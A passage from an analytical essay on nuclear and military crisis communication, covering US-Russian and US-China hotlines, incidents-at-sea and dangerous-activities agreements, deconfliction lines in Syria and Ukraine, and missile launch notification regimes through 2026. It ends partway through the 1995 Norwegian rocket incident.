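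The hotline did less in the Middle East war of October 1973, though The National Interest credits it there too. On 23 October Brezhnev used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that the two powers had arranged, and Richard Nixon promised to press Israel. The dangerous message came the following night, when Brezhnev warned that he might have to act alone if Washington would not join him in sending forces to police the ceasefire. Dobrynin read this letter to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone. Kissinger and a few colleagues raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, and wanted Moscow to notice. They did not use the hotline to explain what the alert meant, and neither government used it in the worst hours of the war, although it was working.

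Leaders sometimes used the hotline when they already understood each other well enough. In December 1979, Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, said in 1983 that the hotline was "invaluable in major crises", and Freeman and McFarland write that the United States and the Soviet Union used it dozens of times. The known messages support the narrower claim that it was most useful when one side was about to do something visible and harmless and could tell the other first.

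Moscow and Washington have kept talking even when relations were worse than in the 1970s, though not always over this link. In October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the Russian defence minister telephoned his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext. The call may have been meant to deceive, but Austin learned from it which story to prepare for. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the presidents still had a secure line but were not using it at the time.

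### The lines to Beijing

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a telephone line between the American and Chinese presidents at a summit in 1997, and their foreign ministers concluded the agreement in April 1998. American defence officials proposed a military line in the early 2000s and got one, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. The two sides added video in 2015.

Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* explains how the two countries' defence hotline works. One capital asks the other for a call or videoconference on encrypted equipment, and the 2008 agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, though ministers may talk immediately if both wish. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they said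 they would check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen."

The table lists the best-known American attempts to reach Chinese leaders or officers in a crisis, and the one call the Chinese side requested. Several attempts went through an embassy or by radio rather than over either hotline.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft, in a NATO campaign, bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang refuses Clinton's call for several days |
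| 2001 | An American and a Chinese aircraft collide | No answer for 12 to 24 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround the surveillance ship *Impeccable* | The telephone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | A Chinese general takes the call |
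| 2021 | Beijing asks for a second call | The call takes place eight days after the request |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Neither the US defense secretary nor the top US general can reach his counterpart |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter struck a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, say it took 24 hours, and quote an embassy official who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". According to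 The National Interest, twelve American calls went unanswered. Morris and Marcrum write that nobody used the presidential line, which had been set up three years earlier. China held the crew for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the landing. Neither side escalated during this time, but neither had much reason to think that the other was about to attack.

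In the balloon case, by contrast, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused to talk. Austin asked for a call on 4 February 2023, within hours of the shootdown, and Wei's ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official, told senators that week that China opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The United States had just done something similar when it called off a visit to Beijing by the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, because of the balloon.

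### General Milley's calls

The calls that did go through took place in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, perhaps one that Trump would order to help him win the election. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Pentagon also learned of this fear through Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called General Li Zuocheng, head of the Chinese military's joint staff, and told him that the United States was not going to attack. According to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who made the calls public in 2021, Milley also promised to call Li beforehand if that changed.

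Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that the defense secretary had directed him to make the October call. He also said that on 31 December the Chinese had asked for another call, which officials scheduled for 8 January 2021. By then a crowd had stormed the US Capitol, and Milley again told Li that the American government was stable and planned no attack.

Freeman and McFarland treat the 2020 call as a success. It is the best example of a US-China line serving its purpose, since it addressed a false belief that might have led Beijing to prepare for war. Milley's denial was easy to make, but his reported promise of advance warning went further, and some politicians later called it treason. Li may not have fully believed him. Woodward and Costa report that Li still seemed rattled during the January call. China's request for that call suggests that the first one had not settled the matter,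 but also that Chinese officials found it useful enough to repeat.

### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

The simplest explanation is that Chinese officers and officials may not speak until the leadership has decided what to say. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders travel down much more easily than information travels up, and officials who talk to a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. Morris and Marcrum add that Communist Party leaders must approve an officer's talking points first. Deciding what to say may take days. This explanation fits the day's delay in 2009 and the eight days before Milley's second call well, but it does not account for February 2023, when somebody had plainly decided to refuse.

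Beijing's suspicion of hotlines fits that refusal better. In Freeman and McFarland's phrase, Chinese leaders see them as "seatbelts for speeders". An American commander who can telephone after a collision may send aircraft closer to the Chinese coast, just as a driver who feels protected may drive faster. By agreeing on how to handle such incidents, China would also seem to accept that the flights are legitimate. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman made much the same complaint in 2021, saying that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Haenle, 2021, *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*).

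The seatbelt argument is coherent, but it depends on American commanders taking more risks because a hotline exists, and evidence of that is hard to find. They continued surveillance flights near China after 2001, when they had just learned that Beijing might not answer a call. The argument also applies poorly to false missile warnings, which aren't caused by commanders taking more risks.

A harsher reading is that China uses silence as a tactic. Morris and Marcrum conclude that Beijing would stall in a crisis until it had the most leverage. They draw on the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, which advises officers "to carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release" in a crisis. It also recommends displays of force and, if those fail, a small battle to prevent a larger one. Haenle reports that some Chinese scholars consider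 military contacts counterproductive because they reduce the uncertainty on which deterrence depends. Chinese leaders are not bound by the textbook or by these scholars' views. But if they did follow the textbook's advice, Washington would have to interpret a deliberate small battle while Beijing withheld an explanation.

Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite put more weight on China's military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, while China is the weaker party and cannot risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. If they are right, China may come to value hotlines more as its arsenal grows and it builds an early-warning system that can produce false alarms.

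Freeman and McFarland also compare the crises. In 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be close and welcomed a call about American intentions. In 2023 it thought it had been wronged and saw no emergency. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the line is more likely to work when Chinese leaders fear an attack. That is mildly encouraging, because a Chinese mistake would be most dangerous then. The pattern is much less reassuring if the mistake is American, for example if Washington misreads a Chinese launch and Beijing feels insulted and refuses to answer.

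### What an unanswered line costs

Morris and Marcrum oppose another hotline because it would give "false hope" of settling disputes quickly. They would rather Washington rehearsed its own crisis decisions, with a clear chain of command and named contacts in each agency. In *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War*, Passey (2024) goes further and calls the discussion "little more than political theater", though he too concedes that open lines are better than closed ones.

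Haenle, who worked on China at the White House, replies that the list of failures is a biased sample because incidents that officers settle quietly do not make the news. He says direct talks with the Chinese military helped in the 2009 *Impeccable* incident. A Pentagon adviser at the time recalls that the telephone "just rang" unanswered during the same incident. Both accounts can be true, since the two militaries did talk a day later. The incident would be a failure in a count of unanswered first calls, even though the contact that followed was useful.

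Hotline equipment and staff cost almost nothing compared with the forces they are meant to restrain. Having no channel at all can do great harm. Freeman and McFarland point to 1950, when China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, and Washington did not ask Beijing whether the warning was serious. The main danger of an unreliable hotline is that officials will rely on it, either by planning on a quick answer or by reading hostile intent into a delay that is only bureaucratic. American officials can avoid much of that danger by expecting silence, which is roughly what Freeman and McFarland advise. They would keep negotiating with Beijing because the talks help repair relations after a crisis, but they would not depend on what the talks produce during one.

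They also have ideas for channels that Beijing might find easier to use. One, from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, is a text line on which a junior Chinese official could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it. This would take US-China practice back towards the 1963 design. An acknowledgement would not tell Washington what Beijing intended, but it would rule out the possibility that the message had gone astray, and it would require no general to improvise. The two scholars would also revive the kind of low-profile meetings that American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s, sometimes as little more than "structured shouting matches", and protect the institutes that run Track 2 dialogues. (Both of them worked at one, the US Institute of Peace, before it closed.)

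### The agreement of November 2025 and what followed

China cut off several military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In late 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore them, but the recovery was uneven. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that Austin spoke with the new Chinese defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, in April 2024. In November Dong declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). China blamed US arms sales to Taiwan.

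A year later Dong did meet Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, in Malaysia. The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) records Hegseth's announcement that they had agreed to create direct channels between the two armed forces to defuse incidents. The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* pointed out that such channels had existed for years. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual and expected little from it.

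The United States and China had further military contact in 2026 but opened no new hotline. At a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theatre Command, whose forces face Taiwan, for the first time. *Chinese and US Theatre Commanders Meet for the First Time* (2026), from the Russian agency Sputnik, reported that both men thought open channels between senior officers would reduce the risk of miscalculation. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that the two militaries then agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It also mentioned the planned channel for AI incidents.

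A US-Chinese working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the Pentagon's principal director for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the talks, which covered "additional channels" for managing a crisis. The United States calls the talks annual. China counts this meeting as the fourth and dates the first to October 2020, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

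The memorandum was moving slowly. *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were holding it up, although both sides hoped to have it ready for the Shenzhen summit. If the report is right, Chinese reluctance was not the only obstacle. The two militaries finished their maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 20 November, a day after the presidents' announcement in Shenzhen. China Military's account of the talks, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), mentioned the existing rules for encounters at sea but no new memorandum. The two sides do not appear to have signed one by early December.

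Xi's purges have removed many of the officers Americans had come to know. The Communist Party expelled Wei, the minister who refused Austin's call, in June 2024, and Yang's predecessor in the Eastern Theatre in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, who held Li Zuocheng's old post and would have been the natural person to take a call like Milley's. Dong survived the purges, but when he met Hegseth he had no seat on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

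The meetings of 2026 show that China has found replacements who are allowed to hold scheduled talks. In a crisis the purges may matter less than the list of names suggests, because the purged officers could not have answered without permission either, but they probably make the delay in answering worse. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has even less reason to speak first or to send Xi unwelcome news, and Xi has fewer experienced generals to give him a soldier's view of an American move. A call between the presidents avoids relying on hesitant officers, but Xi would still have fewer experienced generals to advise him.

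### The line between Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China set up a presidential line in 1998 and connected their defence ministries in March 2008, within weeks of the agreement on the US-China Defense Telephone Link. Their leaders meet often and their forces exercise together, so no publicly known incident comparable to the EP-3 or balloon incidents has tested the lines. Because neither government has published messages from a crisis between them, outsiders cannot tell whether China answers Russia any faster than it answers the United States.

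## Rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close range

A hotline gives leaders hours or days to sort out a misunderstanding, but two captains who meet at close range may have only seconds. In May 1967 Soviet and American warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days, causing nothing worse than dents and broken guardrails. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future instructions to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. The Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, answered that it was "not hard to imagine what might happen" if warships began shooting when they collided (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*).

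A close encounter at sea or in the air can become a crisis if a commander mistakes a mock attack for a real one. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against "demonstrated hostile intent", and an article for the U.S. Naval Institute raises the question of when a jet flying straight at a ship at deck height has demonstrated it. A fatal accident can also start a crisis if each government publicly blames the other and then finds it hard to back down, as happened after the EP-3 collision in 2001.

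Agreed rules can help with both problems. If neither navy aims its guns at the other merely to harass it, a captain who sees a gun turn towards the ship has stronger evidence of a threat. As with launch notices, a careless breach then causes more alarm. If the two navies have a private way to establish what happened, they may settle an accident before it becomes a matter of national honour.

### What the 1972 agreement requires

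The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber made several low passes over an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in November 1970, and Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

The agreement applies to ships and aircraft outside territorial waters. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations and of any vessel that is launching aircraft or refuelling, and a ship that is spying must not endanger the ship it is watching. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American crews, lists the prohibited acts, which include aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side,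 firing flares towards it, shining searchlights onto a ship's bridge and deliberately interfering with communications. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to protect merchant ships. The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, so it does not address collisions between submerged ones.

Captains announce their manoeuvres in a shared code, by flag, flashing light or radio. To make contact, an American crew calls "Russian warship" on the ordinary maritime distress channel, and crews may use plain English if safety requires it. Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

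A captain who thinks the other side has broken the rules reports it promptly, and the navy can raise the case with the other country's naval attaché. Under the instruction, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. The ship sends a full file within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart of the tracks and preferably video, which the Navy considers the most convincing evidence. Admirals from both countries review the cases every year, with diplomats present only as advisers.

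The agreement sets no minimum distances. The Soviet Union wanted them in 1972 but agreed to leave them out on the understanding that the two sides could return to the subject. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about their absence. The United States prefers a general duty of safe conduct, partly because a fixed distance around a ship could be used to argue for keeping American vessels away from a coast. But under a general duty, a pilot can pass very close and claim to have flown safely. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft came within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots.

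### The record, and what else could explain it

The most quoted figure is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, takes it from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. A published year-by-year count is hard to find, and so is the definition of an incident used for these numbers. Still, there is little doubt that incidents became less frequent. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

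Other changes at about the same time may also have reduced incidents. The summit that produced the agreement was the high point of détente. The American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets together in Asian waters, was ending. Soviet captains, many of them inexperienced in 1967 according to Griffiths, had a few more years of practice. Governments also tend to open talks like these after unusually bad years, so incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

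The early 1980s are a better test because détente had ended by then. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea in April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two further incidents by the end of the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviet Union might then say the agreement had been breached, and that the Navy could seek redress at the review. The US delegation flew to Moscow two weeks later but refused the usual outings. Its Soviet hosts were rather hurt and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

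Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans brought a pattern of harassment to the review, "those practices stopped". He also said that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. That September, one of the tensest months of the Cold War, Soviet ships obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreck of Korean Air Lines flight 007. Admiral Sylvester Foley, quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), recalled telling the Soviets that "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and they stopped. These men were proud of the agreement, but their recollections describe specific behaviour that changed after a specific complaint, which is stronger evidence than the fall from 100 to 40.

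The agreement was less useful against collisions that a government had ordered. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Both governments protested publicly. Griffiths reports that the admirals discussed the case frankly at their review four months later and made recommendations. The review helped the two governments agree in 1989 on a common reading of the law, which removed the reason for the bumping.

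Dangerous flying has been common since 2014 despite the agreement. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, about 85% of them interceptions of one aircraft by another. The three-year average rose by more than 60%. Many interceptions are routine, so this count is not comparable with McVadon's. Still, twelve NATO members had such agreements with Moscow throughout. Lawfare ties the rise to worsening political relations, and the historian Yuan Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, argues that even in 1972 the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". That seems too dismissive, since a confrontation without collisions is much less likely to start a war. But the agreement works best at preventing behaviour that neither government particularly values.

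### The 1989 agreement

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the top American officer, suggested extending the naval model to land and territorial waters. His suggestion led to the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990), which took effect in January 1990. It covers four peacetime activities by troops, ships or aircraft near the other side's forces: straying into its territory, using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering its operations in a jointly designated "Special Caution Area", and interfering with its command networks.

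There is a procedure for each. A pilot who has strayed across the border must keep trying to make radio contact, and the other side must give instructions and what help it can. A unit whose communications are failing may tell nearby forces that it suspects them of interfering, and if they find that they are the cause, they must stop. This last rule addresses a serious risk of inadvertent escalation, because jamming can look like the start of an attack. But it works only if the victim can get a message through and the jamming is unintended.

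The agreement also created a joint commission that was to meet at least once a year. There is little public evidence of what the commission achieved, or that any Special Caution Area was created. A 1994 agreement between Russia and China also covers dangerous military activities.

### The weaker arrangements with China

The US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 requires the two militaries to hold talks about safety at sea and in the air. It does not set out signals or ban any manoeuvres. Before the EP-3 and the Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the pilots had no agreed way to communicate, and the Americans did not understand the Chinese pilot's hand signals. The two sides did not discuss the collision under the agreement until a special meeting in Guam five months later.

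In November 2014 the two defence ministries added two voluntary memoranda. One covers notifying each other of major military activities, such as new defence policies, and observing exercises. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters. It draws on a code that Pacific navies had adopted that year, which covers safe speeds and distances, the wording of radio messages and what to do when a ship breaks down. The rules first dealt with ships, and an annex of September 2015 added encounters between aircraft. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) overlooks this annex and says that encounters between aircraft are still left out.

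| | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous activities, 1989 | Maritime consultation, 1998 | Rules of behaviour, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US-Russia | US-Russia | US-China | US-China |
| Main duty | Obey set rules | Follow set procedures | Hold talks | Follow voluntary rules |
| Mock attacks | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Discouraged |
| Last known review | May 2021 | Unclear | November 2026 | November 2026 |

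In 2015, after only a year of the new rules, American officers told reporters that the rules had helped prevent any repeat of the worst recent encounters, according to Marine Link. But in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

China has also used the talks to show displeasure. Its officers failed to appear for a meeting in December 2020, and in August 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024. In October 2023, while they were suspended, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was close to 300.

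The dates do not fit well with the idea that the missing talks caused the dangerous intercepts. The two years began in autumn 2021, before Beijing cancelled any talks. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, and a month later Admiral John Aquilino, who then commanded US forces in the Pacific, said the dangerous intercepts seemed to have stopped. The safety talks did not restart until four months after that. Chinese pilots' behaviour appears to follow decisions by China's leaders more closely than the safety talks. A more recent Pentagon count is hard to find, so it is uncertain whether the improvement has lasted.

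### Why the Soviet model did not transfer

Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed copying the 1972 agreement. Some of Pedrozo's arguments are now outdated, such as the claim that China's navy was too small to deserve treatment as an equal, since it is now the world's largest by number of ships.

The argument that China also uses civilian ships to harass American ones has held up better. The Soviet vessels that bumped American ones belonged to the Soviet navy. In the *Impeccable* incident of 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the American ship's towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of it, while a Chinese naval vessel stood by. An agreement between navies would not have bound the cargo ships. The 1973 protocol would not have helped either, because it only protects merchant ships from warships.

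The United States and China also disagree about the law on military surveillance at sea. A country's territorial sea reaches 12 nautical miles from its coast, and its exclusive economic zone, in which it controls fishing and minerals, reaches 200. China holds that foreign military surveillance inside the zone is a hostile act that violates the "peaceful purposes" clauses of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has never ratified the convention but treats its navigation rules as binding custom. It replies that the text restricts intelligence gathering only in the territorial sea. Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that wrote the convention, acknowledged that it is unclear about whether military activities are allowed in the zone, but he said the negotiators generally understood that they would be.

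The American reading of the law is the stronger one, and China's own navy increasingly relies on it. In February 2022, after an Australian patrol aircraft reported that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at it, both governments accepted that the Chinese ships were entitled to be in Australia's zone. But the stronger legal position does not make a safety agreement easier to reach. A rule for safe intercepts of spy planes assumes that the planes are allowed to be there. Beijing uses dangerous intercepts to object to the flights, so a promise to intercept safely would weaken its objection. Chinese officials have a similar concern about hotlines, which they fear encourage American risk-taking.

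Moscow and Washington had legal quarrels too, as the 1988 bumping showed. But each had a fleet operating far from home that the other could harass, so each had something to offer at the yearly review, as when Lehman's pilots changed how they approached Soviet bombers. American forces operate off China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate off America's, but China will have more reason to want such rules as its fleet travels further.

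### Deconfliction lines in Syria and Ukraine

A deconfliction line is a telephone link between military headquarters whose forces are operating in the same area. The United States and Russia opened one for Syria in October 2015, after Russian aircraft joined the war there. It connected the American air operations centre in Qatar with the Russian air base at Hmeimim, under a memorandum that also set radio frequencies for aircrews. Press accounts from 2017 reported around ten calls a day at busy times.

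The officers mainly settled whose aircraft would be where. In April 2017 the Americans used the line to warn Russian forces before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Moscow said it was suspending the memorandum in protest, but contacts soon resumed. The hardest test came in February 2018, when several hundred fighters attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russians, who said that none of their forces were involved. American aircraft then killed many of the attackers, including Russian mercenaries. The calls made it harder for either government to mistake the battle for a deliberate attack by the other's armed forces.

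On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Russia set up a similar line between US European Command in Germany and the defence ministry in Moscow. Nine months later, an American official said the line had been used for one call, apart from tests. In that call, the United States raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Neither side used the line when a missile landed in Poland that November and killed two people. No later count of calls appears to be public.

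The Syria line was used more because American and Russian pilots shared the sky there every day, while American forces stayed out of Ukraine. The single call on the Ukraine line in nine months is therefore not a sign of failure, but it leaves little evidence of how the line would perform in an emergency. After a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

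### What is still in use in 2026

The agreements of 1972 and 1989 remain in force. The last US-Russian naval review that Anthony and colleagues record took place in Moscow in May 2021, and no later one is known. On 5 February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, which Washington had halted before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). Neither has announced that the naval reviews will resume. American and Russian crews still have the signals and radio procedures, but their admirals have apparently gone five years without a review like the one that once got harassment stopped.

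With China, the rules are weaker but the meetings happen. The two militaries have held maritime safety talks twice a year since 2024. In Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed a year under the 2014 rules and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). At the previous round, in Honolulu in May, the American delegation included the Coast Guard. On the Chinese side, the account from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) mentions only the People's Liberation Army, not the civilian fleets that have caused much of the trouble.

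## Advance notice of missile launches, exercises and nuclear accidents

Governments that test long-range missiles announce many launches beforehand because a missile in flight, unlike a ship at sea, cannot be contacted to find out where it is going. A few agreements extend the practice to exercises and accidents. Officials send these notices in a fixed format under standing orders, so leaders don't have to decide each time whether to talk. This makes the notices much less vulnerable than hotline calls to a short-term downturn in relations.

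### From the launch pad to the warning officers

An agreement signed in May 1988 requires Russia to notify the United States at least 24 hours before it tests an intercontinental missile. This applies, for example, to a launch from Plesetsk, in the north-west of Russia, against a target range in Kamchatka, on the Pacific. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. For a launch from a submarine, Russia need only name a broad stretch of sea as the launch area. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new message.

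The notice goes from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the Russian defence ministry to its counterpart in the US State Department. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, staff at the US centre translate each message immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. In 2023, they kept the centre open around the clock and tested the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

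Neither government publishes its full procedure for using the notices, but the principle is simple. American satellites show where the missile took off and which way it is heading. After its engines stop a few minutes into the flight, gravity largely determines its path, so computers can estimate where it will land. Radars later refine the estimate. Warning officers can then compare the launch point, date and predicted impact point with the notice. If everything matches and only one missile is in the air, they have strong evidence of a test. The notice offers no reassurance if it names Kamchatka as the impact area but the missile is heading for Montana.

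The earlier numerical example assumed a notice that gave the hour of launch. Real notices give a window of several days, so a launch at the announced time is weaker evidence of a test, and an attacker could announce a test and strike within the window. The attacker would find it much harder to make an attack on North America look like a single missile bound for Kamchatka, so the impact area is the most useful part of the notice. The receiver can also use it to decide where to send the ships and aircraft that collect data on a rival's missiles, which the sender may not welcome.

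### The agreements of 1971 to 1989

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for more than 18 years to reach this arrangement. In the arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted joint action against attacks by third countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The United States proposed only that each side inform the other of dangerous events. The agreement of 30 September 1971 mostly follows the American proposal, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii.

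Under the 1971 agreement, each side must tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that could set off one of its nuclear weapons. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement also requires advance notice of missile launches, but only when the missile will leave the country's own territory in the direction of the other, so it does not cover a flight within Russia from Plesetsk to Kamchatka.

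Few accidents have publicly tested the agreement. In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. He had an obvious reason to do so, since American forces could see the burning submarine.

Embarrassment can also discourage a government from reporting an accident. India and Pakistan signed a similar accident agreement in 2007, but when a cruise missile India had fired accidentally flew more than 100 km into Pakistan in March 2022, India did not use its hotlines. Alberque and colleagues report that India acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference, and that some Pakistani leaders still think it was deliberate. A duty to report accidents is weakest in the first hours, when a government may not know what happened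 and would rather not say.

Agreement on launch notices took longer. A 1979 treaty would have slightly expanded the notice requirements but never came into force. Reagan proposed in 1982 that each side announce every test of a long-range missile, whatever its direction, but for some years Moscow would discuss this only as part of a larger arms treaty. In May 1988 the negotiators separated the subject from the unfinished START treaty. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side accepted the idea on a Sunday and produced a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later.

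By then the two governments had a channel to carry the notices. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had campaigned for centres where officials would help manage nuclear incidents and discuss each other's forces and doctrine. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed on in September 1987 have the narrower job of sending the messages that agreements require. Several American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan, but CIA reports from the talks, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, suggest that the Soviet delegation insisted on narrow limits. Those limits may have helped the centres last. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, none of which required a phone call by a president.

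The staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the State Department's centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, a State Department fact sheet, calls this the highest alert level, but the level given in the message was DEFCON 3, the middle of five. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone George W. Bush that day, so he had probably not misread the situation in any case. Moscow had already seen a convincing reason for the alert on television. Still, Washington explained this alert, which it had failed to do with the one in October 1973.

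Under an agreement of September 1989, each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. The agreement would not have covered NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer, in which no bombers flew, but it covers the aircraft that would be most visible if either side prepared for war. Alberque and colleagues report that both sides have used the agreement regularly.

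### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Russian radar crews were used to seeing from that launch site, and it climbed steeply, so it looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could start a larger attack if its warhead exploded at high altitude and blinded the radars.

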